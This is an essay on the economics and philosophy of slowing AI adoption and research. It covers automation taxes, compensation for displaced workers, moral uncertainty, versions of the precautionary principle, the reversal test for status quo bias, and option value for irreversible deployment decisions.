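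Each percentage is the lasting change in consumption equivalent to the loss or gain. For routine jobs, the tax would have turned the displaced workers' loss into a gain of up to 1 percent and reduced everyone else's 8 percent gain by 1 to 2 percentage points. If workers can save, the best policy keeps the technology out entirely for about five years. In effect, the government announces the change in advance and gives people time to save or find another job.

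Protecting pay in a shrinking occupation also gives workers less reason to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, the best tax ends sooner, and in some versions the government is subsidising the technology by 2020 to encourage the last workers to move.

Politics is harder to model. Colombia cut its effective tariffs, which include surcharges and other barriers, from as much as 75 percent to about 25 percent in two years. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that this speed would have been right only if 20 percent of the affected workers could have left each year. But the government had planned a gradual reform, and sped it up because it feared that firms would not believe in a slow one and that opponents would stop it halfway. Lehr and Restrepo's calculation assumes that the government announces a schedule and keeps to it. In practice, people who gained from a tax on AI would soon want to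 keep it, and the tax could end up blocking the transition it was meant to ease.

### Slower adoption without slower invention

Lehr and Restrepo argue that these results do not justify slowing technological progress. In their view, a more gradual adjustment requires only slower adoption, not slower progress in the technology itself. They estimate that if the technology had advanced at half the speed but reached the same level in the end, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower in the automation case and 0.05 percent lower in the China case, even with no tax in place.

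Suppose, for example, that firms use 1,000 robots that cost $100,000 each. A 1 percent tax raises the price to $101,000, and firms do without ten of them. Each of those ten was worth between $100,000 and $101,000 to its buyer, so society loses about $500 on each, or $5,000 in total. Firms pay $990,000 in tax on the other 990 robots, but that money is not lost, because the government can hand it out.

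Now suppose that slower research leaves robots 1 percent more expensive to make. Workers get the same protection, because the competing machine again costs $101,000. But each of the 990 robots now uses an extra $1,000 of labour and materials, which nobody gets back. Society loses about $995,000, nearly 200 times as much as with the tax.

Economists call the loss from a small tax "second-order" because it depends on the square of the tax, so halving the tax cuts the loss to a quarter. The loss from slower progress is "first-order", so halving the slowdown only halves the loss. The workers' gain is first-order in both cases, so a small tax almost certainly does more good than harm, but slower progress may not. Once the best tax is in place, faster progress always raises welfare in this model, because a government that preferred the slower path could imitate it with a higher tax and keep the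 revenue.

The finding against slower progress is an estimate for two historical cases. Where governments leave a technology untaxed, faster progress is most likely to help if displaced workers' consumption falls little, they move quickly, and the technology improves slowly at first. AI might meet none of those conditions, in which case slower progress could be better. The model also leaves out every danger except lost pay, so it doesn't weaken the case for slowing AI research to avoid a possible catastrophe. But people who want to slow research for the sake of displaced workers should probably ask for slower adoption instead.

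### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's tax makes most workers slightly worse off, but it raises welfare in their calculation because they count a dollar as worth more to someone whose income has fallen. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024, *Review of Economic Studies*) argues that a government should slow automation even if it has no interest in redistribution.

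A clerk who is retraining may earn very little now and expect to earn much more in five years. If no bank will lend to her against that later pay, $1,000 now is worth far more to her than $1,000 plus interest in five years. A firm deciding how much to automate compares today's costs with later profits at the market rate of interest. It has no reason to consider that automation takes income from her when she can least replace it. Firms therefore automate too much, too early, and a slower schedule would leave her with more income while she retrains. In the basic version of the model, a tax on automation combined with labour-market programmes makes displaced workers better off and leaves the others no worse off.

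The more realistic version fits American data since 1980. In that version, the best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, the time automation takes to get halfway to its final level, from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to nearly 7 percent over a decade, and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 percent.

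A gain of 0.20 percent is small, and Beraja and Zorzi (2022) had estimated 4 percent in the working-paper version of *Inefficient Automation*. The argument is the same in both versions, but the size of the gain evidently depends a great deal on how the model represents savings, insurance and mobility. A real government could also lose such a small gain by setting the tax somewhat too high or keeping it too long.

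### What the winners owe the losers

The moral argument depends on how the gains and losses are distributed, because a gain in total welfare doesn't by itself show that anyone has a duty. In Lehr and Restrepo's untaxed case, more than a quarter of workers lose while the rest gain about 8 percent. The losers did nothing foolish, since training as a typist in 1980 was as sensible as training as a nurse. If the winners can spare the losers most of the harm and still keep most of their own gain, it seems unfair for them to refuse. The duty falls mainly on governments, since individual winners such as nurses can't slow the spread of word processors.

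Ordinary competition also takes away people's livelihoods, and most of us think it wrongs nobody. A restaurant owner has no complaint when a better restaurant opens across the street, and she can't demand that it wait two years to open. But if she has to close, she can usually find work in another kitchen. When a technology reaches offices and factories across a country within a few years, thousands of people apply for the same openings, and retraining courses fill up. Lehr and Restrepo mention this congestion as an important reason for gradual change, but they left it out of their estimates.

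Governments that subsidise automation already influence its pace, so they bear some responsibility for it. American tax law favours automation, according to research that Beraja and Zorzi cite. They suggest that a government could temporarily lower its subsidies, as South Korea did when it reduced its tax credits.

It is harder to explain why workers displaced by a machine should have priority over other people who have lost their jobs. Someone whose factory closed in a recession has just as much reason to ask for help, and slowing technology does nothing for them. The argument therefore gives stronger support to a duty to help people through a transition than to a duty to slow it down.

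### Paying people instead

If the duty is to help displaced workers, giving them money looks like a better way to do it than slowing the technology. Lehr and Restrepo agree in principle that the government would have no reason to tax the technology if it could pay exactly the workers whom the technology had displaced, and pay them enough. Everyone would get the benefits without delay, and the winners would use part of their larger gains to compensate the losers.

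It is hard to identify the workers who should get help. In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance is meant for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition, but officials have to certify that trade was the cause, which is expensive and partly subjective. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of earnings workers lost to trade, payments under the programme rose by less than one cent. Certification could be even harder with AI, because if a company starts using it and then hires 50 fewer people than it otherwise would have, nobody can identify those 50 people.

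Unemployment insurance and other general programmes avoid that problem, but they can't distinguish a displaced worker from someone who has chosen to work less. When Lehr and Restrepo let the government raise income taxes to fund a more generous safety net, the best increase in the marginal tax rate was only about one percentage point, and the best tax on automation hardly changed. The existing safety net does make the best automation tax lower and shorter-lived, which suggests that a country with generous benefits has less reason to slow adoption than one without them.

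Beraja and Zorzi calculated the cost of giving automated workers the same benefit through wage supplements. The average automated worker would need $19,116 in present value, a little under four months' earnings. The total would be roughly $1.1 trillion, and charging each of the other workers $4,615 would cover only about a fifth of it. Continuing Trade Adjustment Assistance at its 2022 budget of $551 million a year would cost $27.6 billion in present value, about one-fortieth as much as the supplements.

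This comparison makes compensation look worse than it is. Most of the $1.1 trillion would move from some people to others, and the real cost is the harm done by the taxes needed to raise it. Slowing automation also takes income from other workers and from shareholders, but those losses don't appear in a government budget. Compensation on this scale would still be politically difficult, and a legislature that won't vote for it may not vote to slow automation either.

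Some losses are hard to compensate with money. A 58-year-old typesetter who can stay in his trade until he retires keeps his skill and his standing among colleagues as well as his wages. If a change takes 40 years, most people like him retire from the old jobs while young people train for new ones, and relatively few have to switch mid-career. Avoiding such losses is the best reason to give workers more time rather than money, and it is strongest for older workers.

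### Faster than the robots

These estimates come from jobs that computers and robots automated over decades. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the technology's cost advantage grew to 30 percent over 21 years. At an exit rate of 2.7 percent a year, about 43 percent of the original workers would have moved to other jobs by then, not counting retirements. If AI caused the same change in five years, only about 13 percent would have moved.

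In Beraja and Zorzi's simulations, too, slowing automation brought larger gains when the pay gap opened faster than it did after 1980. They also reran the calculation with capital that wears out twice as fast, since AI software may become obsolete sooner than robots, and the gain was almost the same, at 0.19 percent.

The rate at which people move may also have changed. According to the OECD, the old-age dependency ratio in its member countries, the number of older people relative to the number of working age, rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 31 percent in 2023. Older workers have fewer years to benefit from retraining, and some who lose their jobs leave the labour force for good. An exit rate estimated from the 1980s and 1990s may therefore be too optimistic.

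None of this matters much if firms take decades to adopt AI anyway, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

AI could also harm people who have not started work yet. Suppose it takes over the tasks that junior lawyers do. Senior lawyers benefit, because they learned the trade and were paid as juniors before AI arrived. Newcomers find fewer first jobs, or worse-paid ones. A temporary tax would do little for newcomers, because the loss recurs with every new group of graduates for as long as AI does the junior work, even after today's workers have moved. A remedy would have to change how people enter the profession.

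### Not knowing what people owe each other

Moral rules take time to adjust too. The historian of medical ethics Robert Baker calls a technology morally disruptive if it undermines established moral norms without clearly replacing them. In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) develops the view that this disruption harms people. While norms are unsettled, people don't know what they ought to do, so they can't act well except by luck. They also don't know what others ought to do, so they can't tell whom to trust or blame. On this view, people lose something they need to act as responsible adults, whether or not the uncertainty upsets them.

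Nickel's main example, which he takes from Baker, is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s, doctors could keep some patients with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely, although the patients would never wake up. Doctors had sworn to do everything in their power for the sick, which they had understood to mean preserving life. Now neither they nor the families knew whether switching off the machine would be killing the patient or letting him die. Organ transplants made the question more urgent, because the patient's organs could save someone else's life.

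Doctors and the public eventually settled on rules that most people now accept, and the ventilator has saved many lives. This leads Nickel to two objections to the view that moral uncertainty is a harm. If the old rule was worth abandoning, it seems odd to call the doubt that helped to change it a harm. And a careful person who faces a hard new question ought to feel uncertain, so the uncertainty may be a sign of virtue. He therefore sets out a qualified version of the view, on which moral uncertainty does no harm when it is part of moral progress or good deliberation. He doesn't choose between the original and qualified versions, and finds that they give similar guidance about present-day cases such as the mass collection of health data.

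The unqualified version seems more convincing. A family at a bedside in 1965 didn't have the rules that doctors would agree on decades later, and their confusion was a real harm caused by the ventilator, even if its benefits were far greater. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) extends the analysis to the early pregnancy test and the contraceptive pill. It argues that earlier accounts of how technology changes morality can't fully explain why the change is so disruptive unless they include moral uncertainty.

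A teacher may not know whether a student who had help from an AI chatbot has cheated, and the student may not know either. If new versions of chatbots keep changing what counts as help, a school's rules may be out of date by the time it finishes writing them. The school therefore has a reason to limit how often it changes the tools that students may use.

Slowing the technology itself helps much less, because people rarely settle such questions before they meet real cases. Doctors worked out when to switch off a ventilator by treating patients who were on one. If a hospital introduces a diagnostic AI in a single ward, the staff there can work out who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis before other wards face the question. Finishing the system two years later would just delay that discussion by two years.

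## Precaution and the charge of status quo bias

Economists can estimate what clerical workers lost to computers because they have decades of wage data, but nobody has comparable data on whether AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. The precautionary principle is a family of principles under which serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it will happen. The case for helping displaced workers mostly supported slower adoption, but a sound precautionary argument could also support slower research.

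### From Rio to Gardiner

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle in 1992, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government that does nothing because every available measure costs too much still complies.

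The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, is more demanding. As worded in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Precautionary principle understanding science in regulation*, it calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete. The harm doesn't have to be serious or irreversible, and the measures don't have to be cost-effective. The people who propose an activity bear the burden of proof. Decisions must be open and democratic and consider the full range of alternatives. Applied to AI, the statement would require a company to show that its next model was safe.

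Critics complain that such formulations are too vague to guide decisions, as Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) report in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" precautionary principle that uses an exact rule called maximin. Under maximin, a person picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

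As a rule for everyday life, maximin is absurd. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker who can choose between a tedious job at home and a much better one in Chicago, which he would have to reach by plane. The worst outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin tells him to take the tedious job, however good the other one is. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he took from John Rawls:

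- decision-makers have no reliable information about how probable the outcomes are;
- they care little about any gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes that nobody could accept;
- every outcome they consider is a realistic possibility.

Harsanyi's New Yorker knows that plane crashes are extremely rare and cares a great deal about the better job, so Gardiner's principle permits him to fly.

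*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. People may be unable to assign sharp probabilities and decide to act as if the odds were bad, or they may care more about worse outcomes. Gardiner's first condition ties his principle to ignorance of the odds, so the principle would stop applying once people learned them. Someone who cared more about worse outcomes would stay cautious even then.

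### Jonas and the worse forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed a more radical rule, that a bad forecast should prevail over a good one when humanity's existence is at stake. He based the rule on the moral axiom that no action may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). "Essence" extends the rule beyond extinction to changes that would leave people alive but no longer human in the sense Jonas valued.

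In an earlier lecture, *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) had already argued that people's power to act had outgrown their power to foresee and judge the results, so ignorance of the ultimate consequences was itself a reason for restraint. He also noted that dangerous developments mostly seem "innocent in their smallness" when they begin.

Jonas worried more about gradual catastrophe than sudden catastrophe. As Dinneen explains, he thought ordinary fear would mostly protect people from nuclear war, because they can easily picture dying in one. A slow disaster caused by rising production, consumption and population frightens them much less, since it will mainly hurt people they will never meet. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to imagine such a disaster and to let the thought of it frighten them.

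Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, distinguishes Jonas's view from the ordinary precautionary principle. Under the ordinary principle, regulators adopt provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. Jonas thought the mere possibility of the worst outcome was enough to justify precaution, and he expected the uncertainty to be permanent.

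| | Evidence required | Harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 | less than full scientific certainty | serious or irreversible environmental damage | uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | causes not fully established | any harm to health or the environment | take precautions; proponents bear the burden of proof |
| Gardiner | a realistic possibility of unknown probability | an outcome nobody could accept | choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, if little is lost by it |
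| Jonas | a mere possibility | the end of humanity's existence or essence | act on the worse forecast |

Jonas's rule would be very restrictive. A company that tested an AI system for ten years could still never release it, because the tests would not have ruled out every way in which the system could end humanity. Jonas also thought it unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster fails to arrive, because their warning may have prevented it. Warnings do sometimes prevent disasters, but if that possibility always excuses alarmists, nobody can find out that a warning was mistaken. A tiny chance of extinction does deserve far more attention than a tiny chance of bankruptcy, but the size of the loss is enough to explain why, and people can take that into account without ignoring how likely the loss is.

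### The case for slowing AI, step by step

Gardiner's principle offers the most exact way of stating the precautionary argument for slowing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time:

1. If companies go on developing frontier AI at the present pace, the result could realistically be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Nobody has reliable information about how likely that is.
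3. If people slow the development, the worst that can happen is something they could accept.
4. By slowing it, they would give up little that they care about.
5. When all this is true, people ought to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
6. So people ought to slow the development of frontier AI.

The first premise requires only a believable account of how a catastrophe could happen, even if the catastrophe is unlikely. Gradual disempowerment is one candidate. Someone who rejects the premise has to show that all such accounts are unrealistic, which is harder than showing that they are improbable.

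The second premise is roughly true. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates still differed by about a factor of eight. These estimates are too unreliable to calculate with, but both groups thought the chance was well below one half, so people aren't completely ignorant of the odds.

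The third premise looks false. A slower AI programme could still end in catastrophe, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone while people waited. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both options, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. If anything, maximin supports never building the dangerous systems, because building them five years later leaves the worst outcome just as bad.

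A supporter of slowing could answer that it makes extinction less likely. But this compares two probabilities that, according to the second premise, nobody knows. Still, people can sometimes rank dangers they can't measure. A driver on an icy road doesn't know her chance of crashing at 30 miles an hour or at 60, but she knows that 60 is more dangerous. If people know in the same way that slowing AI lowers the total danger, they have a good reason to slow it. The argument then no longer relies on maximin, and critics can dispute the evidence that slowing helps.

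The fourth premise is that people care little about the gains they would give up, but this depends on the person. A healthy person in a rich country may hardly mind if the benefits of AI arrive in 2040 instead of 2035. For a patient whose illness an AI-designed drug could have cured in 2035, the gain above the guaranteed minimum is the rest of her life. That minimum is roughly the present world, in which around 60 million people die every year. Researchers have also measured the lives and money lost to some past precautions.

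On an impersonal view, the condition nearly holds for a short delay, because most of the people who could ever benefit from AI are not yet born and would still get the benefits. On a person-affecting view, it fails for many people who are now old or ill. The length of the delay also matters. People could care little about what they would lose from a six-month pause, which an open letter asked for in 2023, but care a great deal about what they would lose from a fifty-year one.

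Even where all the conditions hold, Gardiner's principle may not add much. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the conditions make the decision so easy that rules which often conflict with maximin agree with it there. Anyone would take a precaution that required almost no sacrifice and was certain to prevent a catastrophe. Gardiner hoped to start with this simple case and move on to harder ones, but Steel objects that it indicates very little about which rule to follow once the conditions are relaxed. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that no single formula captures precaution and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. A ship's captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn, without first working out which course has the least bad worst outcome.

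### Can precaution forbid precaution?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is beyond doubt protects people from side effects, but lets some patients die of the disease the drug would have treated. Withholding the drug and approving it sooner both threaten serious harm, so a principle that forbids any choice that threatens serious harm forbids both.

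The Wingspread Statement's precautionary rule also counts against slowing down AI. A slowdown might delay cures, or give a less careful country time to take the lead, so it also threatens human health. Proponents of the slowdown would then have to prove that it was safe, which they can no more do than a company can prove that its next model is safe.

Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers. They pay attention to what might go wrong with a new technology but take for granted an illness that has always killed people. They also tend to feel a loss more keenly than a forgone gain of the same size. He still accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the costs.

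Steel calls the full criticism the dilemma objection. According to this objection, a weak version of the precautionary principle is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and a strong version is incoherent, because it often rules out the steps it recommends.

The weak principle seems more useful than that. Many people with a financial interest have demanded near-certainty before acting. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades citing gaps in the evidence about cancer as a reason to do nothing. The weak principle defeats the argument that governments should leave AI companies alone until someone has proved that AI is dangerous. But it gives no reason to choose a slowdown over, say, compulsory testing.

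### What consistency can and cannot do

Steel rejects several attempts to rescue the strong principle. One is to ignore any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold. This fails whenever the precaution's own danger also passes the threshold. Another is to judge a precaution only by the danger it targets. A surgeon prescribing antibiotics before an operation would then consider the infection they are meant to prevent, but not the resistant bacteria they could produce. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious effect of one's own action.

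Others reply that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it, so the harms of a technology count for more than the harms of going without it. Steel answers that a government acts when it regulates. If a government bans a medical AI system and patients die as a result, it can't say it merely allowed those deaths.

His own solution is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He defines it through two tests, "consistency" and "efficiency". A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among precautions that pass the first test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

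One version of the precautionary principle is "if an activity could possibly cause human extinction, ban it". But a ban on AI research could possibly cause extinction too, for instance by leaving people without a treatment for some future plague, so this version rules out the ban it was supposed to justify. A more careful version might be "if scientific evidence supports a specific way in which an activity could cause extinction, restrict the activity until tests have addressed it". If such evidence existed for a new kind of AI system, a three-month safety test before release would almost certainly be permissible under this version, because nobody has evidence that waiting three months could wipe out humanity. A twenty-year halt to all AI research might or might not be permissible, depending on how much evidence there is that people will need AI to survive those twenty years. If both were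 permissible and both dealt with the threat, the test would be the more efficient choice.

This is a good answer to the charge that precaution always defeats itself. It also requires supporters of slower AI to collect evidence about the dangers of their own proposal and hold that proposal to the standard they apply to AI companies.

But two people can choose different versions of the precautionary principle, each consistent, and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who requires only a plausible argument may find that AI qualifies as a threat, while someone who requires experimental evidence may find that it does not. The tests also leave out harms too small to trigger the chosen version. A slowdown that caused a million deaths by delaying cures would not trigger a version about extinction, so it could count as consistent. The efficiency test would then check whether another precaution had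 smaller drawbacks, but not whether the slowdown was worth a million deaths. Judging that requires comparing the size and likelihood of the harms on both sides. Precaution therefore creates at most pro tanto duties, which are stronger when the measure is clearly less dangerous than the threat.

### The reversal test

Anyone who weighs those harms may be biased towards what already exists. In an experiment published in 1989, Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then let them swap. About 90 percent of each group kept what they had, although students who could choose from the start split almost evenly. Slowing AI would keep the world closer to the way it is now, so people who support slowing it may likewise prefer the present because it is what they already have.

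In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way of detecting status quo bias in debates about enhancing human intelligence. Suppose someone thinks that raising average intelligence would be bad. If they think lowering it would also be bad, they are claiming that the present level is the best available, or close to it. They then need to explain why it would be, since there are many possible levels and nobody chose this one for being the best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

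People who want AI to develop more slowly don't claim that its present pace is ideal. The test is a bigger problem for people who oppose both a slowdown and a large government programme to speed AI up. The present pace results from investors' budgets, the supply of chips and competition between companies, rather than from any attempt to find the best pace for humanity. The pace is also changing. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks became about twice as fast in roughly a year, anyone who thought the earlier pace was ideal should think the new one is too fast.

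If slower technological development is better, would it be best to stop it altogether? Supporters of slowing can answer no if further delay helps less and less while the losses from it keep growing. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 1,000 years of AI's benefits, that its chance is 2 percent without a slowdown, that safety research halves this chance for every five years of delay, and that each year of delay forgoes one year of benefits. The first five years of delay would then reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 10 years of benefits while forgoing five. The third five years would reduce it by only 2.5 while still forgoing five.

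| Length of delay | Cost of delay | Expected loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 years | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 years | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 years | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |

The best delay in this invented example is a little over seven years, and a delay of twenty years is worse than none. If the initial chance of catastrophe were 0.2 percent, the expected loss without delay would be only 2, and any delay would make things worse. Someone who reasons like this can pass the reversal test, because they have given a reason for stopping at a particular point. But nobody knows the real numbers, least of all how quickly the danger would fall.

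A supporter of slowing AI who thinks earlier technological progress was also too fast should be willing to accept, for example, a world in which doctors got penicillin twenty years later, and few would. Supporters can more plausibly say that most earlier inventions could not have killed everyone, so delaying them would have led to deaths without preventing a comparable danger. Nuclear weapons are an exception, and it isn't strange to wish that they had arrived more slowly. This answer limits the argument to dangerous capabilities, so it doesn't support slowing an AI system that only reads X-rays.

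Bostrom and Ord also described a "double" reversal test, which can be adapted to the pace of technology. Suppose an earthquake wrecks several chip factories and halves the speed of AI research, and governments respond by paying for enough extra research to restore the old speed. A few years later the factories reopen. Research will then be much faster than before the earthquake unless governments withdraw the money. People who would leave the money in place apparently think faster progress is good, so they need a special reason for opposing the same spending before the earthquake. People who would have welcomed the slower research, though not the earthquake, are not attached to the old speed.

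### Reasons for staying where we are

Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to resist change in both directions. Moving from one state to another has transition costs, even when the new state is no worse than the old one. With AI, these costs are larger for workers and institutions when change comes faster, which is a reason to prefer a slower pace than the present one. But a government that suddenly halted AI training would also impose transition costs, because it would leave companies with idle data centres and researchers without work. It would therefore have a reason to announce a slowdown well in advance.

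Risk can also justify keeping the technology we have. People already survive with it, while nobody has tried living with much more capable AI. Giving up existing technology would also be dangerous, since billions of people depend on modern farming and medicine. A person can therefore oppose a large change in either direction without being biased. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes good surprises as well as bad ones, and that the familiar state has dangers of its own. So the argument from risk works only if the bad surprises would probably do more harm than the good ones would do good. That seems plausible when the bad surprises include extinction, which would also end any chance of later good ones.

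The argument also supports existing technology much more strongly than it supports the existing pace of AI. Humanity has lived with antibiotics for about eighty years, but with very rapid progress in general AI systems for only a few. Surviving those few years is weak evidence that the same pace will remain safe as the systems become more powerful.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and denied that attachment to existing things is always a bias. His essay "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011) argues that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. Suppose a museum could turn an old painting into a slightly better one by scraping off its paint and reusing it. Most of us would object, even if we agreed that the new painting would be better, because we value that particular painting and not just the amount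 of beauty in the museum. Cohen, a socialist, did not extend this protection to injustice, and he accepted that a large enough improvement could justify the loss.

If Cohen is right, a person can fail the reversal test without making a mistake. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that some preferences for the status quo may be rational for this reason. The museum's visitors would reject both a slightly better painting and a slightly worse one, without having to claim that the present painting is the best possible. Cohen's view also gives people a reason not to let AI successors replace humanity, even if the successors would have better lives. Robin Hanson's observation that values have always changed doesn't answer this, because Cohen is concerned about losing particular valuable things, and earlier generations may also have had good reason to regret such losses.

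Cohen's view gives much less support to a general slowdown. If AI is going to end the craft of literary translation, slower development might let the craft last forty more years instead of ten, which has some value on this view. But a country that wants to keep the craft alive can pay people to practise and teach it, however fast AI develops. People who are ill now also exist and are irreplaceable, and some of them would die if a slowdown delayed their treatment.

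## Irreversible steps, option value and learning

People often learn more about a technology's effects over time, although Jonas thought they would never know enough about the ultimate ones. Gardiner's principle applies only while nobody knows the odds. If people will soon know much better whether a technology is safe, and could not undo its introduction, they may have a reason to wait even when introducing it now looks good on average. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

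### An example with two periods

Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow full deployment of a new AI system, and only two periods matter, of perhaps five years each. Deployment normally yields a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 20 percent chance that the system has a hidden flaw. If it does, deployment yields minus 6 in the second period, and nobody can withdraw the system because hospitals, banks and power companies have come to depend on it. The government counts both periods equally and wants the best result on average.

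| What the government does | What it assumes | Arithmetic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys fully now | nobody can undo it | 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−6) | 0.6 |
| Waits one period | time alone reveals any flaw | 0 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.8 |
| Waits one period | only use reveals a flaw | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Runs a 10 percent trial | nobody can undo the trial, but it reveals any flaw | 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.6) | 0.78 |
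| Deploys fully now | people can withdraw a flawed system in time | 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 1.8 |

A government that thinks it must deploy now or never will deploy now, since 0.6 is better than nothing. If the flaw will be discovered even without deployment, for instance by researchers in a laboratory, waiting is better still, because the government gives up a sure benefit of 1 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 1.2 in the second.

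If only use reveals the flaw, the government learns nothing by waiting. Deploying in the second period would then be worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the government would never deploy. A small trial solves this problem because it can reveal the flaw through use. It yields a tenth of the first-period benefit and, if the system is flawed, leaves society stuck with only a tenth of the harm.

If people can withdraw a flawed system, waiting merely postpones the benefits. This assumes that they discover the flaw before it does its damage, since even an easy recall does little good afterwards.

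Whether to wait also depends on the chance of a flaw, p. Deploying now is worth 2 − 7p, and waiting to find out whether there is a flaw is worth 1 − p, so waiting is better only if p is above one in six. If p is 10 percent, deploying now is worth 1.3 and waiting only 0.9, so the government should take the irreversible step.

### Why learning favours waiting

Economists first worked out this reasoning for land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered natural areas whose future value nobody yet knows. If people leave a valley wild, they can still build on it later, but once they build they can't restore it. Arrow and Fisher found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to preserve the valley, and that efficient policy generally restricts development to some extent. Claude Henry reached a similar result in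 the same year.

For an all-or-nothing choice, the result is easy to prove. People can't act on new information after they have taken an irreversible step, so better information leaves the value of deploying now at 0.6 and can only raise the value of waiting. Expecting to learn more may therefore lead someone to wait when they would otherwise have deployed, but not the reverse.

In the example, waiting is worth 0.8 if the government expects to learn and 0 if it doesn't. The difference of 0.8 is the quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. A government that ignored the prospect of learning would compare 0.6 with 0 and deploy. If it first subtracted 0.8 from the value of deployment to account for the lost option, it would get −0.2 and correctly choose to wait.

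As the OECD explains, this reasoning requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Someone who opposes delaying AI can therefore argue that its dangers are already well understood, that its effects are reversible, or that waiting would teach people nothing.

The information also has to be good enough to change what people do. Suppose a period of testing would catch a flawed system only half the time. If the tests found nothing, the chance of a flaw would fall from 20 percent to about 11, and the government would deploy. But it would sometimes deploy a flawed system, so waiting would be worth only 0.8 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.2. The tests have to catch more than five in six flawed systems before waiting beats deploying now, which is a demanding standard. People who want to pause AI for safety research should explain what they expect the research to find.

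### When the result can fail

Many choices are a matter of degree. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, imagined a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways. She can pave more later but can't restore what she has paved. Suppose an acre is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 4 less as farmland than as road in the next decade. If she will learn nothing more, leaving it unpaved has no advantage on average. If she will learn which is true before the decade starts, she can keep the acre if it is worth more as farmland, gaining 4 compared with paving today, and pave it otherwise, gaining nothing. Better information therefore adds 2, on average, to the value of not paving the acre today.

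Epstein's general condition uses a function J(x, ξ), the best result people can expect later if they choose x now and come to hold the beliefs ξ. The slope of J in x measures how much a little more x now will help later. Better information spreads people's later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the slope is a convex function of beliefs (curving upwards), this spread raises the slope's average, so people should choose more x now. If the slope is concave (curving downwards), they should choose less. If it is neither, the direction depends on the details. For the farmland, the slope is convex because the planner keeps an acre only when keeping it turns out to be worthwhile.

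A person saving for the future may react in the opposite way. Suppose she must decide how much to spend this year, and will learn next year how well her later investments are likely to do. The prospect of learning seems to give her a reason to save more now, because she can't get back money she has spent. It also gives her a reason to spend more now, because the information will help her invest better and she can therefore expect to be better off later. Epstein found that the result depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. She saves more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1.

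Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found something similar for goods that may do damage later, such as a potentially toxic substance. In their model, expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means how strongly a riskier future makes people save. People who expect scientists to tell them how to handle a danger may reasonably accept more of it now.

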